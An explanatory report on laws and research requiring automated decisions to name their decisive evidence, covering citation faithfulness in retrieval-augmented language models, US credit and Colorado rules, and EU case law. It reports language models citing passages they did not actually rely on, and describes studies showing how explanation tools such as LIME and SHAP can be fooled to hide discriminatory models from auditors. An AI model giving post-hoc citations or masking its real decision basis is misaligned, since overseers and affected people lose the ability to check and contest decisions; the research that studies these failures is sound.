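# Requiring AI decisions to name their decisive evidence

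## What makes a piece of evidence decisive

Many laws, products and research proposals require an automated system, or the organisation that runs it, to name the evidence behind a decision. US credit law has long required lenders to give reasons for refusing a loan. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, and AI search engines attach links to their sentences although no law requires it. The purpose is to let an overseer check the result, who may be the person affected, a doctor or caseworker, an auditor, a court, a regulator or another AI system.

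Decisive evidence is the part of the input without which the system would have decided otherwise. An overseer would like to see this evidence but gets the cited evidence, which is whatever the system or its operator names as the basis for the decision and can differ from the decisive evidence.

### A refusal, and what it would take to contest it

An archived White House statement of principles for automated systems describes an older person with disabilities who lost home care paid for by Medicaid, a US public health insurance programme. The decision went against past practice, and the person's lawyer could not find out why it was made. It was only at a court hearing that a witness mentioned the state had recently adopted a new algorithm for deciding who qualified.

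Suppose the state had been required to name its evidence, and its notice had cited only an assessment form on which a nurse had ticked that the client could dress without help. The lawyer would still need to find out whether the form exists and belongs to this client, whether being able to dress counts against home care under the state's rules, whether the tick affected the algorithm's result, and whether anything in the file but not in the notice would have produced the refusal anyway. Proving the tick wrong would restore the care if the refusal depended on it, but not if the refusal came from another entry.

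*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) identifies findings that should lead decision-makers, by their own standards, to reverse a decision. One is a wrong value in the data, if the same model would decide the other way given the right value. Another is evidence outside the model's fixed list of inputs. A student accused of cheating, for example, can bring dated drafts that the detector did not use. A third ground, which no cited document could reveal, is that developers could have trained many equally good models from the same data, and those models disagree about some individuals. If 30 per cent of them would approve an applicant and 70 per cent would refuse, a model drawn at random from the set has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about that applicant, whichever answer is right.

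On this analysis, standard explanation tools give a person much less than decisive evidence would. A counterfactual explanation ("you would have got the loan with $5,000 more income") can show that a model treats two nearly identical people differently. Even if both should get the same answer, this proves only that the model is wrong about one of them, who may not be the person complaining.

### Four properties of cited evidence

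The lawyer's questions correspond to four properties that cited evidence can have: it exists, it supports the decision, it caused the decision, and it leaves out nothing decisive.

Whether a cited source exists is usually the easiest thing to check. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, recall that early versions of ChatGPT, which had no search component, commonly produced broken links and invented titles, which a single lookup can expose. Checking support, also known as citation correctness, takes more work because the overseer has to read the source and judge whether it backs the statement on its own. Faithfulness means that the cited source played a causal part in producing the output, which the overseer can't establish by reading the source more carefully. *ProvenAI* (2026), which describes a tool for tracing generated answers to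 their sources, therefore scores the fit of the citations and the influence of the sources separately. It measures influence by removing a source and checking whether the answer or the citations change.

Completeness poses a different problem, one that accountants have long faced. *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the US audit regulator (PCAOB), lists "existence or occurrence" and "completeness" as separate claims a company makes about its accounts. An auditor can test a recorded sale by going from the ledger to the warehouse, but an unrecorded sale has no ledger entry to start from.

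Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, applies the point to software agents. In one example, a firm states that a person approves every external email. Digital signatures can protect the agent's log entries from later tampering, but they cannot reveal an email that the agent never logged. Zhao proves, under an explicit model, that nobody can establish such a claim without a second record that the agent does not write, such as the mail gateway's delivery log. A lawyer who can see only the state's notice and not the file behind it is in much the same position.

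### Answers from documents and answers from memory

Faithfulness is a particular problem with language models because they can get an answer either from parametric memory, the facts that training has left in their weights, or from text supplied with the question. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's prompt. The model then writes an answer with markers pointing to the passages. It generates those markers in the same way as the rest of its text, so they are not a log of where each fact came from.

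Wallat and colleagues illustrate the trouble with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The model has two passages in front of it. One contains the sentence that the capital of Germany is Berlin, and the other praises Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the passage about the capital. It may have taken the answer from there. It may equally have had "Berlin" from training and then picked out a passage that agreed, which is post-rationalization: reaching an answer first and attaching a fitting source afterwards. The output is identical. The citation is correct in both cases, but it is faithful only if the passage did some of the work. Had the model cited the nightlife passage merely because the word "Berlin" occurs in it, a careful reader would have noticed. (The same group went looking for the habit in a commercial model, by planting words in passages that the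 model had not cited for them.)

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found a mechanism in one fairly small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that could produce citations of this sort. They put the same question to the model twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and copied internal activations from one run into the other. For a question about the capital of Uganda, the place to look was the word "Uganda" in the question itself. Copying the activation there was enough to restore or break the citation, although the wording of the question was the same in both runs. The model seems to mark a name as one that also occurs in the document, and to cite partly on the strength of that match. Its internal state at the moment of giving the answer was not among the strongest influences on whether it cited.

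Models sometimes answer from memory and still cite a source. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value, typically a date, throughout the supplied passages and asked the question again. A model that still gave the original value was evidently not relying on the passages. Across six open models, this happened for 1.2 to 15.7 per cent of the claims that the method could classify. In the four larger models, between 89 and 100 per cent of the claims that kept the original value still carried a citation. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because the rate depended on how far the false date lay from the true one, and the largest model had 14 billion parameters, which is small for late 2026. One model could produce 220 claims without any documents, but it followed the altered passage for 191 of them.

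Whether a model relied on the source it cites matters little to someone who only wants to know the capital of Germany, because the passage is good evidence for "Berlin" however the model arrived at the answer. It matters more to the home-care client, who hopes to undo a decision by correcting the evidence for it. Correcting a form that the system never relied on won't change the decision.

### When removing the evidence changes nothing

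Decisive evidence can be defined as evidence without which the decision would have been different. This definition borrows a test from the law of causation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the dominant test in Anglo-American courts is whether the victim would have suffered the harm "but for" the defendant's act. Evidence that meets this definition is necessary for the decision. Evidence is sufficient if it would lead to the decision without the other evidence in dispute.

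The two usually go together in simple cases, but not when several pieces of evidence show the same thing. For example, suppose a housing agency refuses a grant to anyone whose income is over a limit. An applicant's file holds a payslip (document A) and a tax return (document B), and each shows an income over the limit.

| Evidence in the file | Decision |
|---|---|
| A and B | Refuse |
| B only | Refuse |
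| A only | Refuse |
| Neither | Approve |

Either document is sufficient and neither is necessary, a situation known as overdetermination. The but-for test, applied literally, gives the silly result that neither document caused the refusal. Courts reject this reasoning for people and hold both wrongdoers liable when each did enough to cause a harm. Andreas and Guenther (2022) describe how philosophers repair the test, by asking whether the outcome would depend on A if B were absent. It would, so A counts as a cause, and by the same reasoning so does B. For an overseer, it is probably simplest to treat the pair as the decisive evidence, because removing both flips the answer.

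If the agency's notice cites only the payslip, it leaves out the tax return, which is enough on its own for a refusal. The payslip exists, supports the refusal, and may well have contributed to it. But an applicant who shows that the payslip belongs to somebody else will still be refused because of the tax return. An auditor who removed one document at a time would make the opposite mistake and conclude that neither mattered, because the refusal would stand each time. The same test would fail with three documents if any two were enough for a refusal.

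The table would look the same even if the agency's software used only the payslip. This would happen if the software read the payslip first and stopped as soon as it found an income over the limit, leaving the tax return as a backup.

A language model can draw on its parametric memory as well as the documents it is given, and nobody can remove that memory the way they can remove a document. Abbas and colleagues cite this as one reason why deleting a source is a weak test of whether a claim came from it. The model can often produce the same answer from the remaining sources or from memory, whichever source it used originally. If we delete both passages about Berlin, for example, the model will very likely still answer "Berlin".

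### Justification and explanation

An overseer who asks why a decision was made may want a justification, which shows why the decision is right, or an explanation, which shows what produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour. But a corrupt Chancellor might introduce it because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. The reduction in obesity would still justify the tax, but it would not explain why she introduced it. Evidence supports a decision when it helps justify it, but naming that evidence is faithful only if it helps explain the decision.

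Overseers differ in whether they mostly need a justification or an explanation. A doctor deciding whether to follow a recommendation mostly needs a justification. If the cited trial favours the drug for this kind of patient, it matters less how the system came to suggest it. A person who has been refused needs an explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability as having enough information to demand that a decision be revoked, and points out that the burden of finding the error falls on the person concerned. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, says that someone who can see the input data can object that an item was incorrect or irrelevant, or that something relevant was missing. The person refused also needs some justification, because an objection has to address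 the rule.

A regulator looking for discrimination needs explanations across many decisions, because a lender with a forbidden motive could probably find a respectable justification for each individual refusal. An auditor who only wants to know whether a model is reliable can learn much of that from its track record, without explanations or justifications. A court usually wants both the grounds on which the body acted and an argument that those grounds were lawful. Another AI system can easily check whether a source supports a statement, but to learn what caused a decision, it would need permission to rerun the original system on altered inputs.

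### The case for the requirement and the case against

One argument for making systems name their evidence is that it saves time, because a good citation lets somebody read one passage in a minute instead of a long file. Another is that it gives people grounds for appeal. The White House document mentions a benefits system that denied people payments because of data entry errors and other flaws, which came to light only after somebody demanded an explanation and got one.

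Advocates also hope that having to write down their reasons will deter people from deciding carelessly. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 professionals who work with algorithmic systems, and 22 per cent reported that employees had changed their behaviour after record-keeping was introduced, in many cases for the better. One said that colleagues became "more careful" with customer details. These are self-reports about record-keeping in general, so they offer only modest support for deterrence. Finally, an auditor can later search the records for patterns. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a record makes an organisation answerable, but produces accountability only if the explanation can lead to a consequence such as a correction or a sanction.

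The main worry on the other side is false reassurance. Van Dort and Heuss argue that citations a model merely appends create a false sense of security, especially for people who lack the expertise to judge the underlying documents. The organisation may also benefit from reassuring people. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) notes that whoever provides an explanation could in theory shape it to make a challenge less likely.

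Some people also write reasons just to satisfy the rule. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) made 164 variants of three invented decision records, each variant with one defect, and ran them through an automatic format check. The check rejected every variant with a deleted compulsory field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record in which the claim, the rule applied and the route for a challenge were all blank. Stricter automatic checks can catch more of these defects, but a well-formed but false record passes all of them. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 23 of the 100 respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping, and one described people changing data in bulk to fit their targets and changing it back after the audit. Huang and Grote report a more basic objection from critics, who think a right to explanation holds algorithms to a standard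 that human institutions have never met.

These claims can all be true, even in the same place, but they predict different results. If naming the decisive evidence makes checking quicker, overseers who are given it should catch more wrong decisions in the same time than overseers who are not. If it mainly reassures overseers, they should let more wrong decisions through when the citation looks good. If a rule deters baseless refusals, there should be fewer of them after it takes effect. If it leads only to box-ticking, the refusals should stay the same and only the wording of the notices should change.

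## Reasons for refused loans and job applications in the United States

In 1976, long before lenders used machine learning, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) to require lenders to give reasons for adverse decisions. A lender that refuses an application, closes an account or worsens its terms must send the applicant a statement of specific reasons or explain how to get one. Regulation B, which implements the act, and its official commentary require lenders to give the principal reasons, which must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

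This requires faithfulness, because a lender cannot cite a reason that would have justified the refusal if something else produced it. The commentary also forbids lenders from leaving out any principal reason, which partly ensures completeness. The legal requirement for support is much weaker. A lender must name the factor but need not explain why it counts against an applicant. In the commentary's example, a lender must disclose the age of the applicant's car if it was a real reason, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

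Federal law gives people refused a job no general right to know the reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) does require any employer, landlord or insurer that turns somebody down because of a consumer report, such as a credit report, to notify them. If the decision also used a credit score, the notice must include the score and the key factors that lowered it, usually no more than four. The score may be only part of why the person was refused, so a lender that lists these factors has not met its separate duty under ECOA to give the reasons for its decision.

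### Complex models and standard checklists

In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, told lenders that the same duty applies when they use complex algorithms, even ones they do not understand well enough to explain. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) covers the sample form attached to Regulation B, which has a checklist of common reasons. Lenders may use the checklist, but if the real reason is missing from it, they must change the form or tick "other" and write the reason in, instead of ticking the nearest item.

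The bureau's examples show how specific it wanted lenders to be. If an algorithm refuses somebody credit because of their profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably break the law, even if the lender treats profession as a sign of future income. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would likely have to name the type of shop or goods. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission sued a card company, CompuCredit, alleging that it reduced credit limits for customers who used their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

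The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but lenders' duty to give reasons does not depend on the circulars. It comes from the statute and Regulation B, and the ban on ticking the nearest listed reason comes from the regulation's commentary. By its own terms, the 2023 circular imposes no legal requirements on lenders. The circulars added worked examples and indicated how the bureau then meant to enforce the law.

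### From a score to a list of reasons

Regulation B largely lets lenders choose how to work out their reasons for refusing a loan. For scoring systems, its commentary describes two acceptable methods and allows others that give similar results. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average.

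An invented scorecard shows how much can hang on this choice. The pass mark is 200, and the applicant scores 160.

| Factor (maximum points) | Applicant | Average for narrow passes | Shortfall | Average for all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record (90) | 45 | 52 | 7 | 75 | 30 |
| Card balances (65) | 30 | 55 | 25 | 45 | 15 |
| Length of credit history (60) | 25 | 42 | 17 | 35 | 10 |
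| Income (80) | 60 | 54 | −6 | 70 | 10 |
| Total | 160 | 203 | 43 | 225 | 65 |

A lender that gives two reasons would name card balances and length of credit history if it compared the applicant with those who narrowly passed. If it used all applicants for the comparison, it would name payment record and card balances. Either notice would be lawful for the same refusal.

They are not equally useful to the applicant, who needs another 40 points. A perfect payment record would add 45. No other factor could add more than 35. So if the late payments on file belong to somebody else, correcting them would win the loan, and yet the first notice would not mention them. A longer notice would include the payment record, but only in third place. (The commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help anybody.)

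Points on a scorecard add up, but in most machine-learning models the effect of one factor depends on the others, so no factor has a fixed number of points. A common way to divide the result among the factors is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to share a group's gains among its members. The calculation starts with a reference applicant and switches the factors one at a time to the real applicant's values, recording how much the score changes at each switch. Because the order can matter, the calculation repeats this for every possible order. A factor's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that factor switches.

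As a formula, let n be the number of factors and v(S) the score when the factors in the set S have the real applicant's values and all the others have the reference applicant's. The Shapley value of factor i is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in S switch before i. The values for all the factors add up to the whole gap between the two applicants. On an ordinary scorecard they equal the shortfalls in the table, apart from the sign.

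Another example model has three yes-or-no factors. A late payment subtracts 20 points, high card balances subtract 15 and a short credit history subtracts 10. Having both a late payment and high balances subtracts a further 30. An applicant with none of these problems scores 240, and one with all three scores 165. The pass mark is again 200.

If the reference applicant has none of the problems, the late payment is switched before the high balances in half of the orders and lowers the score by 20 points. In the other half, it is switched after them and lowers the score by 50, so the average is 35. The same calculation gives 30 for the high balances and 10 for the short history. The results differ for other reference applicants.

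| Reference applicant | Points lost to late payment | Points lost to high balances | Points lost to short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| No problems (scores 240) | 35 | 30 | 10 |
| High balances only (scores 225) | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Late payment only (scores 220) | 0 | 45 | 10 |

All three reference applicants would get the loan, so a lender could defend any of them as a fair comparison. The lender's choice determines whether the late payment is the main reason for the refusal or plays no part in it.

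The but-for test gives a more consistent answer. Without the late payment the applicant would score 215, and without the high balances 210, so either change would reverse the decision. Without the short history the score would be 175, still a refusal. A lender that used the second reference applicant and gave two reasons would name the short history, even though it was not decisive, and omit the decisive high balances. Real software usually averages over many reference applicants, which makes such extreme results less likely, but someone still has to choose those applicants.

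### Methods that disagree, and lenders that might choose between them

Lenders can also choose among explanation methods. LIME, a popular alternative to Shapley values, uses the lender's model to score many altered copies of the applicant's data, then fits a simple weighted sum to the results closest to the original. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets, one of them German credit records. The methods often disagreed about which factors mattered most and in what order. When the researchers showed conflicting explanations to people who work with these tools, many chose between them by rules of thumb, such as trusting the method they already knew.

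Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being faulty. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022), Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju showed that eight well-known methods all approximate a complicated model with a simple one in the neighbourhood of a particular case. The methods differ in how they define the neighbourhood and measure error, and none is best for every neighbourhood. This is a good defence of the methods, but it does little to help a refused applicant. The law requires an explanation of why that person was refused, and neither Congress nor the regulator has said which neighbourhood the explanation should come from.

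A lender could also set out to deceive. LIME and SHAP (the latter is the standard software for estimating Shapley values) test a model by having it score artificial applicants, which combine features of different people and often look unlike anyone real. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* by building a system that first predicts whether an applicant is real. It uses a discriminatory model for applicants it classifies as real and a harmless model for the rest. The explanation tools therefore mostly test the harmless model and often report its innocent factors as the reasons, while real people get decisions based on their race or gender.

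Carmichael and Scheirer detected this trick in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2023) by looking for models that treat artificial inputs differently from similar real ones. A subtler version leaves the model unchanged and alters only the sample of people used as the reference group. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues used it in *Fooling SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2023) to reduce the apparent importance of a sensitive factor by up to 90 per cent, choosing samples so that an auditor's statistical checks would not detect the bias.

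Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that the party giving an explanation can shape it without outright fraud, by choosing the method, its settings and the reference data. The person receiving the explanation can't show that these choices were wrong, because there is usually no agreed correct explanation to compare it with. An auditor with full access to the model is better placed to challenge the explanation, but could instead test the model directly.

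These laboratory demonstrations did not uncover cheating by any lender. A lender using a simple scorecard also has less leeway, because anyone with the points table can redo the sums. Still, the demonstrations suggest that whether a list of principal reasons can be trusted depends on choices the applicant never sees.

### Colorado's new law

Colorado will extend this kind of notice well beyond credit on 1 January 2027, when the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* takes effect. The law covers automated tools used in decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, although many health-care organisations and insurers are largely exempt. It replaces a 2024 law that never took effect. According to the law firm Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI act*, legislators dropped some of the most controversial parts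 of the earlier law, including compulsory impact assessments and a duty of reasonable care.

The act applies when a tool "materially influences" a decision, which requires the tool's output to be more than a trivial factor and to affect the outcome. An employer therefore has to determine whether the software's score influenced the hiring decision before it gets to any reasons.

If it did and the decision went against somebody, the organisation has 30 days to send that person a plain-language description of the decision and of the tool's part in it. The person can then ask for the tool's name, version and developer, and for the types, categories and sources of personal data used. They can correct false data, but not opinions, predictions or scores. They can also ask for a human to reconsider the decision where this is "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must look at the available primary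 evidence, must not simply default to the tool's output, and must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind it.

The act does not expressly require the notice to give reasons for the decision. It leaves the details to the attorney general, who published draft rules in August 2026, revised them in October and adopted a final version on 19 November. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips said the August draft went "well beyond the statute" in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*.

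The adopted rules make it harder for an employer to argue that its software played no part in a decision. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes a rule that presumes an output about a person, such as a rank, score or recommendation, influenced the decision if the employer reviewed it before or while making that decision. To rebut this presumption, the employer needs evidence that the recruiter considered other material, had enough time to do so and could overrule the software.

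The October version applied the presumption only if the output was also consistent with the final decision. Staney's account of the adopted rule does not include this condition. If it was dropped, the presumption now also covers recruiters who saw a score and went against it.

### What Colorado counts as a reason

The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, is the fullest account of what the attorney general's office intended, though the adopted rules may differ in detail. Like federal credit law, the draft required organisations to give the principal reasons for a decision accurately and specifically. They could give "credit score and length of employment" as reasons, but not "internal standards or policies".

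The draft also accepted "health condition information" as specific enough. This standard is much less demanding than the CFPB's reading of federal law, under which "purchasing history" would probably fail. "Health condition information" names a category of data but not what the data showed. Somebody with another patient's diagnosis in their file would learn that health information affected the decision, but would have to request the record to find the mistake.

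The draft went further on inferences. If software guessed a job applicant's socioeconomic status from their employment history and address, and this was a principal reason for rejecting them, the employer would have to disclose both the guess and the data behind it. The draft treated scores similarly. In one example, a landlord charges a tenant a higher deposit because of a risk score of 82 out of 100 for property damage, based on rental history and credit score. The landlord would have to disclose the 82 and both sources. The tenant could correct the rental history but not the risk score.

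Two other provisions came close to requiring organisations to name their decisive evidence. An organisation had to disclose any factor that led to automatic refusal under its own standards, such as an income above a programme's $75,000 limit. An applicant who could show that the income figure was wrong would then know that the error mattered to the decision. If the problem was missing information, the organisation had to list what it needed to decide.

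Organisations often buy their software and may not know how it works. Under the August draft, an employer that could not accurately explain the principal reasons for a decision was breaking the law even if it had bought the software from someone else. The draft was less strict with developers, who "should" provide instructions, "as appropriate", for finding the primary factors behind a particular output. The act does require developers to pass on information that organisations reasonably need for their notices, but lets them withhold trade secrets if they disclose that they have withheld something. In practice, this would push employers away from software whose makers can't supply reasons, since an employer could hardly use it to reject people lawfully.

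Under the draft, some rejected job applicants could also learn less than others about why they were rejected. In one example, an employer uses software to pick 10 of 87 applicants for interview, relying partly on consumer reports. It sends the other 77 the notice that the FCRA requires for such reports. That notice would also satisfy Colorado's rules if the employer added some information about the software and the applicants' rights. Relying on a federal notice works well for refused loans, because ECOA already requires reasons. But the employer doesn't have to explain in an FCRA notice why it preferred other candidates, so these 77 people could learn less than applicants whose employer used no consumer report.

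Some of the rules changed between August and November. The draft's definition of financial services did not mention loan servicing or debt collection, although one of its examples involved a bank sending a debt to collectors. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted definition expressly includes both. The adopted rules also specify when a company may refuse a request for human review.

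California has its own rules on automated decisions, which take effect on the same day. They apply only to businesses above certain size or data thresholds, and only when software makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A hiring tool falls outside the rules if a recruiter understands its score, considers other information and can overrule it. People covered by the rules can ask how the system processed their data, including its parameters and output, and how the business used the output. This may be more informative than Colorado's notice, but people have to request it, as they do under the EU's right to an explanation. Businesses must also offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human, with some exceptions, including for certain hiring tools.

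### Objections from business and consumer groups

Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, gives the US Chamber of Commerce's case against the October version. His most interesting objection is that the presumption of influence confuses correlation with causation, because a trained recruiter may reach the same conclusion as the software for independent reasons. The presumption would still apply, so the employer would get no credit for careful human work unless it could prove that the work took place.

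He has a point about causation. If the recruiter would have rejected the applicant anyway, the score was not decisive, and the case resembles the payslip and the tax return that each justified the same refusal. But nobody can tell this from the outcome, which is the same whether the recruiter thought independently or just accepted the score. The employer holds nearly all the evidence of which happened. Asking it to keep that evidence seems more reasonable than asking a rejected applicant to prove what the recruiter was thinking.

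The Chamber also opposed naming every source of personal data. The August and October versions both required organisations to name their sources, including particular data brokers, courts and former employers. The October version also presumed that an organisation knows where its vendors got their data. Crenshaw calls this infeasible for companies with many suppliers and proposes categories instead, such as "public records". The burden may well be real, but a category is little help to someone trying to correct a false court record, who needs to know which court or broker supplied it. His fallback proposal, to name whoever supplied the data directly, would at least give that person someone to contact first.

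The Chamber warned that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a proprietary model operates and then game it, for instance to commit fraud. This is more plausible for somebody who collects thousands of scores than for one tenant who learns that hers is 82. The Chamber wanted organisations to disclose only the categories of data behind a score.

Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups also objected to the short period before the rules take effect and to possible conflicts with existing laws. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules, but organisations will have had about six weeks.

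The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, three consumer groups, welcomed the proposed rules in October as a step forward but thought them too weak. They warned that organisations could use some provisions to evade responsibility. The act itself allows an organisation to withhold trade secrets if it tells the person it is doing so, and to refuse a human review that is not commercially reasonable.

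### Enforcement and litigation

Only the attorney general can enforce the notice requirements in Colorado's act, so applicants who get a false or empty explanation cannot sue over it. ECOA, by contrast, lets refused borrowers bring their own cases. Until 2030, Colorado's attorney general must also give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, unless the violation cannot be fixed or was knowing or repeated.

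The legislature gave the attorney general's department only $46,190 for this work in the 2026–27 financial year, assuming that the act would require an extra 0.4 of a full-time post. According to Crenshaw, the department has told businesses that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adjust. A polite, specific notice that is wrong may be hard to detect under these conditions, because somebody would have to compare it with the model.

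Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April over the 2024 law and that enforcement was suspended. Because the legislature has replaced that law, it is unclear how much of the case remains or whether the suspension would affect the new act. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many enforcement actions were taken and how many organisations were given time to fix violations.

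## The European Union: explanations on request and published reasons

EU law makes organisations give reasons for automated decisions in two ways. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people can ask for an explanation of a decision about them. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), online platforms must give a reason every time they remove or restrict something a user has posted, and send a copy to a public database.

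### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the leading judgment on the GDPR right. The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) had rated her not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment. The Austrian data-protection authority ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about how the assessment worked. D&B went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had.

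Article 22 of the GDPR generally bars organisations from making purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. There are exceptions, such as when a contract requires such a decision, but the person can then usually demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets people obtain their data and "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The phone company made the final decision about CK, but D&B's score still counted as an automated decision, because the court had ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it (Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* summarises the ruling).

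D&B had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It had also told her a score that showed her to be a very good credit risk, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal of a €10 contract. An Austrian federal court found in 2019 that D&B had explained too little, and the decision became final. D&B disclosed nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, concluded that the company had done enough. CK then went to court to have the decision enforced.

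The Vienna court hearing CK's case asked an expert what D&B would have to disclose. The expert listed the personal data used, the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. D&B would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same method in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The court then asked the Court of Justice, among other things, whether CK was entitled to enough information to verify that the decision rested on what D&B had told her.

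### What the company had to explain

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that legal scholars had argued for years about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice held that it does, reasoning that people can't properly use their right to contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it. CK could therefore demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data.

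The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, much as US credit law does. D&B could not comply by describing a method that would have produced the good score. If a different score led to the refusal, D&B had to explain how it reached that score and why the two differed.

The GDPR requires the information to be concise and easy to understand, and the court held that neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard. Even if the calculation is complex, the customer must be able to tell which of her data the company used. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which would be a counterfactual explanation.

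The court did not say that CK could have the expert's list of other people's scores. It pointed out that she could check the accuracy of her personal data through the general right of access. But she could find that D&B had her age and address right and still not know whether it had used them as it described. To learn that, she would probably need help from a regulator or a judge.

The court's ruling on trade secrets makes such help possible. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's data, must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled out this blanket exception because the interests must be weighed case by case. Colorado's act, by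 comparison, lets companies withhold trade secrets.

A judge who can see the formula and the other scores can test whether the explanation is true, which an applicant in Colorado has no obvious way to do. But the process is slow, and few people would go through it over a €10 phone contract, as CK did. More than five years passed between the Austrian decision in CK's favour and the ruling in Luxembourg, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

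### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The GDPR right covers only fully automated decisions, although the SCHUFA ruling interprets that category broadly. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies to any decision based on a high-risk system's output, even if a human made the final decision. It covers the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as recruitment, education, migration and access to essential services. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, the person can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the "main elements of the decision taken". This wording leaves open whether the organisation must identify the evidence that would have changed the outcome.

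It is also unclear when the right starts. The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions, so formally the right already exists. However, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the act's main rules on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For the systems in Annex III, those rules now start on 2 December 2027. They include the rule that classifies the systems as high-risk, so an employer could argue that nobody can use Article 86 until then. A rejected applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III and that legislators did not change the article when they postponed the other rules. Relying on the earlier date would be unwise until a court decides.

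The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Further copies of the same model are exempt too. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* describes this as a structural gap in the law. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. A private recruiter that kept using unaltered software from 2027 might never have to explain a decision to anyone under Article 86, although the GDPR would still apply to fully automated rejections.

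### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

The Court of Justice suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough for CK. However, Freiesleben and colleagues argue that such explanations give people weak grounds for a challenge, because the error they reveal may concern somebody similar rather than the person complaining. There may also be no error, since similar people do not always deserve the same answer. For example, a lender can properly treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently because only the 18-year-old is legally an adult.

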